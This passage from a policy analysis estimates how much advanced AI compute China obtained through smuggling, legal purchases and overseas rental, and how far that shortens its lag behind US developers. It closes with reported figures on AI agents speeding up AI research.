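| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction. China then restricts H20 imports itself. |
| December 2025 | The United States allows licensed sales of the faster H200. |
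| November 17, 2026 | Nvidia announces a halt to all sales to China. |
| November 19, 2026 | A BIS rule on remote access takes effect and formally ends most of the Diffusion Rule. |

The newest rule covers chips that never enter China. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around export restrictions by using data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two main requirements. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. They also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

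"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or about 300 B200s. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would be more than 100 times the threshold. The threshold applies to linked sites together, so operators can't avoid it by dividing a customer's chips among them.

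Data centers that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. Enforcement may be difficult. According to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026), a Malaysian minister said on December 1 that the authorities lacked proper records of who had bought chips in the country. Nanos and colleagues write that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Congress is considering further restrictions, including the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act.

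### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute had physically entered China in breach of US rules by the end of 2025. It built two Monte Carlo simulations, one based on reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on reports of sellers inside China. Each simulation repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and records the range of results.

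The first model starts with 12 alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers that total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the estimate to account for smuggling that neither journalists nor the authorities noticed.

The following rough version uses a single value for each input. Suppose that three-quarters of the chips in the Supermicro case reached China, along with half of those missing from the cloud company Megaspeed and all of those in the smaller cases. That makes about 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI's central assumptions are that reports are 80% accurate and that 25% of smuggling comes to light:

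191,000 × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that only about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers and scales the total up. For the months when China couldn't legally buy the H20, it also allows for much larger dealers, such as one that reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. The median estimate for both years is 700,000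 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the first because indictments contain specific quantities. The blended median is 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is higher than any weighted average of the two models' medians that favors the first, because both models allow a small chance of very large totals, and the average of two draws is high whenever either draw is very high.

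Averaging the two models' estimates also narrows the interval, but the extra precision is justified only if their errors are independent. They may not be, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of the compute inside China. At the maker's prices in the Supermicro case, that is about $12 billion worth of servers. This is 40 times the $300 million used earlier to represent the documented cases in Anthropic's post.

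### Which assumption matters most?

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk began with that figure and added its own simulation for 2025.

| Estimate (H100e) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | | | 13,000 to 599,000 (2024 only) |
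| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ChinaTalk used CNAS's result and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for its resale model. Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates differ partly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

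The assumed share of smuggling that becomes known matters much more. In the rough calculation above, changing that share from 25% to 10% raises the total to 1.5 million H100e, and changing it to 80% lowers the total to 190,000. The range between these two results covers almost the entire interval of Epoch AI's first model.

Epoch AI based its 25% on research into tax evasion, where the authorities detect about a quarter of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because financial records can expose a company's earlier deals once investigators catch it. That is reasonable, but the export controls are only four years old. David Rybicki, a defense lawyer quoted in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), said most investigations take years, so current ones may not lead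 to charges for several more. If so, the public record for 2025 is still far from complete, and the detection rate so far may be below 25%.

A single case can also change the result. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro charges and 312,000 after them.

SemiAnalysis's figure is more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that it excludes the chips Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Tom's Hardware, in *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, converted the 1.5 GW to "up to 1.5 million" chips, or one kilowatt per chip. That is probably too many if most of the chips are recent, because Colossus 2 uses about 2.1 kW per B200 equivalent. The 1.5 GW would support about 1.2 million H100e at Colossus 1's efficiency and 1.8 million at Colossus 2's. Both are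 well above Epoch AI's median, though SemiAnalysis also counts chips that arrived in 2026, and outsiders can't check most of its data.

### The main cases

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the compute on Epoch AI's list, and no court has yet found wrongdoing in either case.

| Case | Alleged size | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion | 141,000 | US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026; one, a co-founder, pleaded not guilty |
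| Megaspeed | 50,000 chips, about $1.7 billion | 111,000 | The Justice Department is investigating; the company denies smuggling |
| Chinese gray market, spring and summer 2025 | $1 billion in three months | 44,000 | Press investigation by the Financial Times |
| Singapore server case | $390 million | about 15,600 | Singapore charged three people; one, a cloud company's chief executive, pleaded not guilty |
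| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | 1,776 | Plea deal in the United States |
| Florida case | 400 A100s | 126 | Federal prosecution; the authorities stopped two more shipments |
| Orders placed from 2023 | $170 million for the first order | none | US authorities arrested three people in March 2026; the orders had failed |

Adding the rows together could count some chips twice, because some of those in the Supermicro servers may also be among the chips that the Financial Times found on sale. Epoch AI's list has no single entry for the Singapore case, so the 15,600 H100e figure combines two entries, worth $250 million and $140 million, which add up to the total that Singapore's prosecutors gave.

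The Supermicro indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. It also says that the front company couldn't have stored or used what it bought and that most of the servers went to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) makes a similar point about a Bangkok firm that reportedly received the servers. The servers would have needed over 100 MW of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred MW. This supports the claim that the servers went elsewhere, but it doesn't establish where.

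The Megaspeed case is more doubtful. Singapore-based Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. An Nvidia audit in late 2025 found about 86,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them. However, Nvidia had told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, and two of these denied holding any Megaspeed servers. Epoch AI considers the evidence weak and thinks it possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

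Grunewald cites a larger allegation, published after Epoch AI made its estimate. The Information reported, based on two anonymous sources, that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, worth at least $7.5 billion. Leong (2026), in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, interviewed one of The Information's bureau chiefs and described the $7.5 billion as a gap that suggests there were other intermediaries. It isn't clear how many of these chips were also among Megaspeed's purchases. At the prices used above for smuggled hardware, $7.5 billion would buy 330,000 to 420,000 H100e, more than all the cases on Epoch AI's list. If the report is accurate, the lower half of Epoch AI's interval becomes much less plausible.

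Researchers who count only documented shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted chips to China and Hong Kong between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes, and says these figures almost certainly understate the real flow. Seizures are also small. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports one in October worth roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

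### What trade statistics add

Customs records can reveal shipments that never led to a court case. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers, they would amount to 140,000 to 180,000 H100e, about a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

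But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. Nanos and colleagues note that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. China therefore counts a Taiwanese server that arrives through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan does not count it as an export to China. This helps explain why China reports 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan as Taiwan does. These figures also include ordinary servers, which China can buy legally.

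Prices help to distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. That is about the cost of eight Nvidia Blackwell chips at the prices given earlier, and far more than the cost of an ordinary server. The average rose sharply in 2026, and they estimate that year's suspicious trade at $11 billion or more. If all of it were smuggled AI hardware at 2025 prices, it would amount to 480,000 to 610,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate for the previous two years combined.

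Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes a different account from The Information, which reported that the United States had cracked down on smuggling about a year earlier and that Chinese companies had then turned to renting. Both accounts could be partly right, because rental may have grown faster while smuggling continued. But there is no sign in the trade figures that smuggling fell in 2026.

### What Nvidia concedes and what it disputes

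At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on December 3, Jensen Huang told the chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman reports that House lawmakers had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours two days earlier.

According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said the diversion happened far down a complicated supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", and that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips. He also said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating.

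Huang's account of the inspections weakens that defense. He said that Nvidia had tried to check Megaspeed's shipments, many of which stayed in boxes for weeks or months, and came to suspect that Megaspeed didn't want every box inspected. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Less than a month before the hearing, Huang had said that Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia may have counted them before or after Megaspeed blocked some of its checks, but it has not published a count that would settle the matter.

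Nvidia also disputes how useful smuggled hardware is. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* reports that, after the Supermicro charges, the company called diversion "a losing proposition" because Nvidia provides no service or support for such systems. ChinaTalk agrees that the lack of support could make large clusters hard to run, but says it isn't clear whether other engineers can fix the hardware. Chinese buyers are willing to pay up to twice the maker's price, which suggests that they expect the servers to work.

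### Legal sales

ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 460,000 H100e of foreign AI chips between 2020 and the end of 2025.

| Chip | When China could buy it | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | late 2023 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
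| AMD MI308X | same period as the H20 | 32,500 | 22,000 |

The H20 accounts for nearly half of the compute. The H800 accounts for a quarter, although Nvidia could sell it for only about a year.

Legal sales could have become the largest route in 2026 because of the H200, which is as fast as an H100 and has better memory. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) reports that the licenses allowed up to 75,000 chips per customer. Ten customers at that limit would have received more compute than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to the end of 2025. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, just over half of one customer's limit. American policy limited sales, but so did Beijing, which was blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia's halt in November then ended the legal route,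 at least for now.

### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent the newest Nvidia chips in another country without breaking American law, although it couldn't buy them. In December 2025, for example, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to 37,500 H100s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie also found at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities that had tried to get restricted technology through foreign cloud services. Chinese customers in Southeast Asia often reserve capacity for five to seven years.

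King's study, published in May 2026, estimated upper and lower limits for the compute that Chinese companies rent. For the upper limit, King started with the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, then subtracted China's purchases and the chips of companies that don't rent them out, which left about 16 million. Subtracting the compute that American frontier developers use left 11 million, and further deductions left about 9 million that anyone could in principle have rented. The lower limit, 670,000 H100e, comes from press reports of Chinese companies renting chips.

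King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower limit, if the reports are accurate. The upper limit assumes that Chinese companies rented all the compute on the market. ChinaTalk's simulation gives about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its largest input is a cluster that Oracle built with ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and it adds an allowance for unreported deals. None of the four large American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese customers.

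Chinese developers have trained models at foreign sites. According to Parekh's summary, Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers outside China, and those chips played a vital role in training Kimi K3. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but that delay matters little if the whole run takes place at one foreign site. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents which indicate that Moonshot also rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, but Moonshot disputes them.

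The new rule has already disrupted this market. Moonshot dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. Chinese companies will lose much of this compute in February unless BIS grants licenses or they find ways around the rule. The United States cannot take back chips that have already been smuggled into China.

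### The routes ranked by volume

| Source of compute | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggling | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk |

The table includes Chinese companies' own chips for comparison, although many contain the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC. The four figures add up to about 3 million H100e, and rented and smuggled chips make up 55% of that total. Grunewald puts their share at almost half. ChinaTalk uses a lower figure for smuggling and gets a total of 2.8 million. A ChinaTalk colleague reached the same total separately by estimating how much compute China's models need.

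The ranges of the estimates overlap so much that smuggling could be the largest source or the smallest. The ranking also depends on whether the chips are used to run models or to train them. If each of the 1.5 million H20s is worth at least one H100 for running models, as ChinaTalk suggests, legal sales gave China more capacity for that work than smuggling or rental did. For training, most of the best foreign hardware came through smuggling and overseas rental.

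## Do a few hundred million dollars of diverted chips matter?

How much diverted chips matter depends on how many there are and who gets them. To show both effects, this section uses the example of $500 million of current AI servers, about the amount that the U.S. Department of Justice alleges the defendants in the Supermicro case diverted in roughly three weeks. The results below are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.

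### What $500 million buys

According to Epoch AI, the $2.5 billion in that case bought servers with about 141,000 H100e:

$2.5 billion / 141,000 ≈ $17,700 per H100e

$500 million / $17,700 ≈ 28,000 H100e

That is about 16,000 chips, half of them B200s. Chinese buyers may pay dealers 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, at which $500 million buys 14,000 to 19,000 H100e. The calculations below use 28,000 H100e because the sums in the indictment are what the front company paid the maker.

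If 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed goes into useful work, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes:

10^26 / (28,000 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 9.0 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 104 days

| $500 million of servers compared with | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | more than $720 billion | less than 0.07% |
| Colossus 2, October 2026 | 1,475,000 H100e | 1.9% |
| AI compute inside China, end of 2025 | about 2 million H100e | 1.4% |
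| One training run | 10^26 FLOP | complete in 104 days |

The diverted chips look negligible in the first three rows. Colossus 2 alone added 28,000 H100e roughly every ten days between June and late October. The chips look much more significant in the last row, because Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the models it released in 2026. The diverted chips could do the computation estimated for Kimi K3, one of China's best models, in 25 days.

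### From chips to months

By the lag formula, a follower with *k* times less effective compute than the leader trails by ln k / ln g years, where *g* is the yearly growth in effective compute. If extra chips multiply the follower's compute by *m*, the lag shrinks by:

ln m / ln g years

If the 28,000 H100e are spread evenly across China's 2 million, *m* is 1.014, and with g = 20 the lag shrinks by 0.0046 years, or about two days. If a single developer with 50,000 H100e gets them all, its compute grows 1.56-fold and its lag shrinks by 0.148 years, or 54 days.

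| Change | m | Effect on the lag, g = 20 | Effect on the lag, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 H100e spread across China | 1.014 | 2 days shorter | 3 days shorter |
| 28,000 H100e for one developer with 50,000 | 1.56 | 1.8 months shorter | 3.0 months shorter |
| 14,000 H100e (double the price) for the same developer | 1.28 | 1.0 month shorter | 1.7 months shorter |
| China loses all diverted chips | 1.49 | 1.6 months longer | 2.7 months longer |

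The same shipment can therefore be worth two days or two months, depending on how concentrated the chips are. It would also be worth only two days to OpenAI, which had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025.

The last row uses Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e, about a third of the compute inside China. Removing all the smuggled compute would add two to three months to a lag that evaluators put at four to eight months. The uncertainty about smuggling affects the added lag more than the choice of *g* does. Over Epoch AI's interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, the added lag ranges from less than one month to about five months.

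A single delivery also helps less as the buyer's fleet grows. Once the developer in the example has 150,000 H100e from other sources, the extra 28,000 shorten its lag by only three weeks. It would need more and larger deliveries to keep the two-month gain. The total volume of diverted chips and how concentrated they are therefore matter more than any single shipment, unless that shipment goes to a developer with few other chips.

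### Who received the chips?

In most public cases, the hardware has been traced only as far as a middleman. In one that The Wire China followed in detail, a Houston shell company agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for around $160 million, and lied to Lenovo about who would use them. Two Chinese companies, neither of which looks like a final user, paid for the chips through intermediaries. One was a Hong Kong logistics company with apparent ties to a Shenzhen firm that serves data centers.

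Sales inside China are just as hard to follow. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* describes online groups that match buyers with hundreds of traders and data center suppliers. One distributor compared the trade to a seafood market and said there was no shortage.

The known buyers are a mixed group. One broker on Epoch AI's list arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Two firms installed Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). One of them offered its hardware, including a 72-chip GB300 rack, as collateral for a $14 million bank loan. Jensen Huang had claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle, since a rack can weigh more than 1,500 kg. The loan filings are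 good evidence that at least one reached China, but they don't show whose models it runs.

#### Traces in the models

The best evidence about AI developers comes from the models themselves. Before training begins, a program fills the model with random numbers. It generates them from a starting number called a seed, and their arrangement also depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the original pattern.

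Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for patterns that match these traces. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, which have 148 or 152 cores, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation. The strongest match for each of the six models was at least 49 standard deviations above random variation, whereas the best chance match in a search that large should be about 8. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

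Unemployment Labs then estimated how many chips each final training run needed, assuming that the chips that created the starting numbers also did the training. The costs below use its price of $70,000 per chip, which it derived from ByteDance's deal in Malaysia.

| Model | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range | Cost at $70,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | $140–210 million |
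| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | $140–175 million |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | $77–116 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | $70–105 million |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | $35–42 million |

A few hundred million dollars is therefore more than the cost of the cluster used for any one of these runs. The chip counts are rough, but the same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek's V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. Research and experiments need many more chips, and Unemployment Labs thinks the companies have probably spent billions in total on restricted hardware.

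None of this shows where the chips were. Moonshot probably rented its Blackwells abroad, which was legal at the time. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Signs of Blackwell use in Kimi K3 are therefore weak evidence that chips were smuggled into China.

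#### DeepSeek

The case against DeepSeek is stronger. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was building its next model with thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that the claim "seems far-fetched". According to The Decoder, DeepSeek might have wanted Blackwell chips in particular because they have special hardware that speeds up sparse attention, a technique DeepSeek uses to make its models cheaper to run.

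In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in a cluster at its data center in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips from the model (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). DeepSeek released V4 in April, and in November Unemployment Labs found Blackwell traces in both versions.

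The official was therefore probably right about the type of chip, which makes the claim about Inner Mongolia more believable. But that claim still depends on one anonymous person who declined to explain how the government knew. If the claim is correct, smuggled hardware worth $100 million to $300 million trained one of China's best models, which CAISI placed about eight months behind the frontier.

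Other Chinese developers have done well without Blackwells. The newest models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Tencent that Unemployment Labs could read all matched Hopper chips in its test. The test can't distinguish the H800, which China could once buy legally, from the H100, which it never could, so some of these models may also have used smuggled hardware.

### Would a buyer get the full benefit?

The 54-day gain in the example depends on one developer getting all 28,000 H100e and using them as well as an American company would. Much of the gray market is too fragmented for that. Epoch AI cites one vendor whose customers ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another who described a single order of 2,000. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 27 years on 300 H100s and four years on 2,000.

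Large diversion schemes could supply enough chips for a large cluster, but the chips may not work well together. If half of the 16,000 chips are B200s and the rest are older models, a developer would probably give the two groups separate jobs, because the older chips would slow down the B200s in a single run. The B200s alone, equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, would need nearly five months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

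An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centers from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Breakdowns are a problem at this scale. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on almost the same number of chips, had an unexpected interruption about every three hours. A buyer in China would need spare parts and engineers who can keep the chips running without Nvidia's help.

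This lowers the value of the chips but is unlikely to make them useless. If faults and poor maintenance cut useful work from 40% of peak speed to 30%, the run takes 139 days instead of 104, and the developer in the example gains about 43 days instead of 54. Many smuggled chips also arrive in complete servers, with the fast links between neighboring chips already in place. Nvidia may yet make such servers harder to hide. Mollman reports that Huang told the Senate the company had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips.

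Lack of skill is a smaller obstacle for the leading developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group have all trained models on what appear to be Blackwells, and DeepSeek's methods for saving compute are among the best in the world. The appliance maker and the buyers of 200 chips are more limited by skill and are unlikely to produce a leading model, however much hardware they have.

#### What would they have used instead?

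Smuggled chips add nothing if the buyer could easily have obtained others, but buying legally has been a poor substitute. Deccan Herald reported that conditions attached to the H200 approvals were still holding up shipments in February 2026. Nvidia has since stopped selling to China.

Renting abroad was a good substitute until the licensing rule of November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. By the lag formula, a six-month delay corresponds to losing between 59% (g = 6) and 78% (g = 20) of a developer's compute. That fits earlier reporting that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia chips through foreign data centers. But the match is only weak support for the formula,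 because the forecast comes from unnamed people close to Moonshot, which has an interest in making the rule look harmful or, to its investors, survivable.

Z.ai's delays show why the effect of chips is hard to isolate. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

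If the rental market closes, smuggled chips will become much more valuable. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had about 1.9 million H100e of foreign chips well suited to training: 660,000 smuggled, about 1.03 million rented, and about 216,000 in legally bought A100s, A800s and H800s. With g = 20, losing the smuggled chips adds 1.7 months to the lag, or 5.6 months if the rented chips are already gone. The second figure is too high because it leaves out Huawei's chips and the H20, but losing the smuggled chips would still matter more without the rented ones. The new rule therefore gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to smuggle.

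### The argument over the stakes

People who think diversion hardly matters usually compare it with the computing capacity the United States is building. They are right on that comparison, because no plausible amount of smuggling would let China match American capacity. Epoch AI notes that its median estimate of all compute smuggled over two years is comparable to what xAI alone had at the end of 2025.

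Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, made a more careful version of this point about the Houston case when he told The Wire China that such schemes were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 to a million chips that frontier development requires. His argument holds for a developer that wants to lead, because it needs a large fleet for experiments as well as training, but it is less convincing for one that wants to follow closely. The Houston company's order was for about 7,000 chips, and that many H100s could do the computation estimated for Kimi K3 in about 100 days.

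CNAS takes the opposing view. Its announcement, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), says smuggling has probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" American attempts to restrict China's access to advanced AI. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. It also found that the estimated profits from three smuggling cases exceeded BIS's annual enforcement budget.

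The word "significantly" is hard to justify across that whole range. If smuggled chips made up the same share of China's total stock, the formula with g = 20 would put their effect at about one day for a 1% share, two weeks for 10% and two months for 40%. CNAS describes its estimate as an extrapolation from known cases, not a count of confirmed ones. Epoch AI's later figure of about a third of the compute inside China supports the upper part of the range, so it supports CNAS's conclusion better than CNAS's median did.

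Erich Grunewald, who wrote the CNAS paper with Tim Fist, takes a view between these two, that smuggling is serious but doesn't make the controls ineffective. Comparing smuggling with what China could otherwise have bought supports this. Goldman Sachs expected Chinese cloud companies to invest $70 billion in 2025. If they had been free to spend a third of that on Nvidia servers at the maker's price, they could have bought about 1.3 million H100e in one year. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000. Beijing might have limited such purchases, but dealers' prices also indicate that demand far exceeds what smugglers can deliver.

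The controls caused those prices, and a buyer who pays double gets half as much compute for the same money. Smugglers also have to spend money and effort on concealment. The Justice Department alleges that the Supermicro defendants set up thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to find, and that two men used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them.

This middle view fits the numbers best. Smuggling probably shortens China's lag by a couple of months, a substantial part of the delay the controls can realistically impose, but it still leaves Chinese developers with far less compute than their American rivals. Heim adds that stopping all smuggling would not be worth the cost. A sensible enforcement agency would concentrate on the largest flows and on buyers who can train strong models, and worry less about orders of a few hundred chips.

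### Military and cyber uses

Some users don't need a frontier cluster. Heim points out that quantities like those in the Houston case may go to research institutes or to military users who run simulations on smaller clusters. C4ADS traced 56 restricted chips to universities and institutes, most of which have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. The buyers paid $1.7 million for the chips as part of larger contracts with obscure suppliers. Fifty-six chips fill only seven servers, so the purchases are evidence that such institutions want the chips, but not that they have many.

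Nvidia disputes that China's military relies on its products. Its spokesperson told The Wire China that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare", and Huang made a similar argument to the Senate. The "millions" are hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate of Huawei's output, about 1.3 million AI chips for 2024 and 2025 combined. But it is plausible that China has enough domestic chips for its military, because military users probably need only a small part of the supply and the government could give them priority.

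Cyberattacks are a better example of what a modest amount of hardware can do. Under the earlier assumptions, one attempt to attack AISI's simulated network takes about 75 hours on one H100. The 28,000 H100e in the example could complete about 9,000 attempts a day. Because the attempts are independent, the chips could be spread over dozens of small sites. A weaker model would succeed less often (Kimi K3 got only about halfway through the network on average), but running many attempts can make up for part of the difference.

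Export controls can do little about such uses. A Chinese agency that wants 28,000 H100e for cyberattacks needs 1.4% of the computing power already in the country, and it can use legally bought H20s, which are good at running models. Stopping a $500 million shipment would deprive China of a useful training cluster, but it would hardly affect a military or intelligence agency that the government is willing to prioritize.

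## Does a compute lead grow or shrink over time?

A developer with more compute can run more experiments and more AI agents, which may lead it to better training methods. Better models also earn more money, which the developer can spend on chips. Both effects make a lead grow, but it shrinks as methods spread to rivals and as a given capability takes less compute to reach each year. For the next two or three years, the American lead seems more likely to grow than to shrink, because American companies earn far more from AI and Huawei's output may fall further behind Nvidia's. After 2030, whether it grows or shrinks depends on Chinese advances in chipmaking, and nobody can predict when those will come.

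### How AI research could speed itself up

The argument that a compute lead grows over time starts with developers using their models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. In the second quarter, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold gain in output, which the company also thinks is somewhat too high.

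The agents do best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open-ended project, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

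That works out to about $22 per agent-hour. A developer can therefore add AI researchers cheaply as long as it has the chips to run them and their experiments, so a compute lead might be self-reinforcing.

### What METR found at Anthropic

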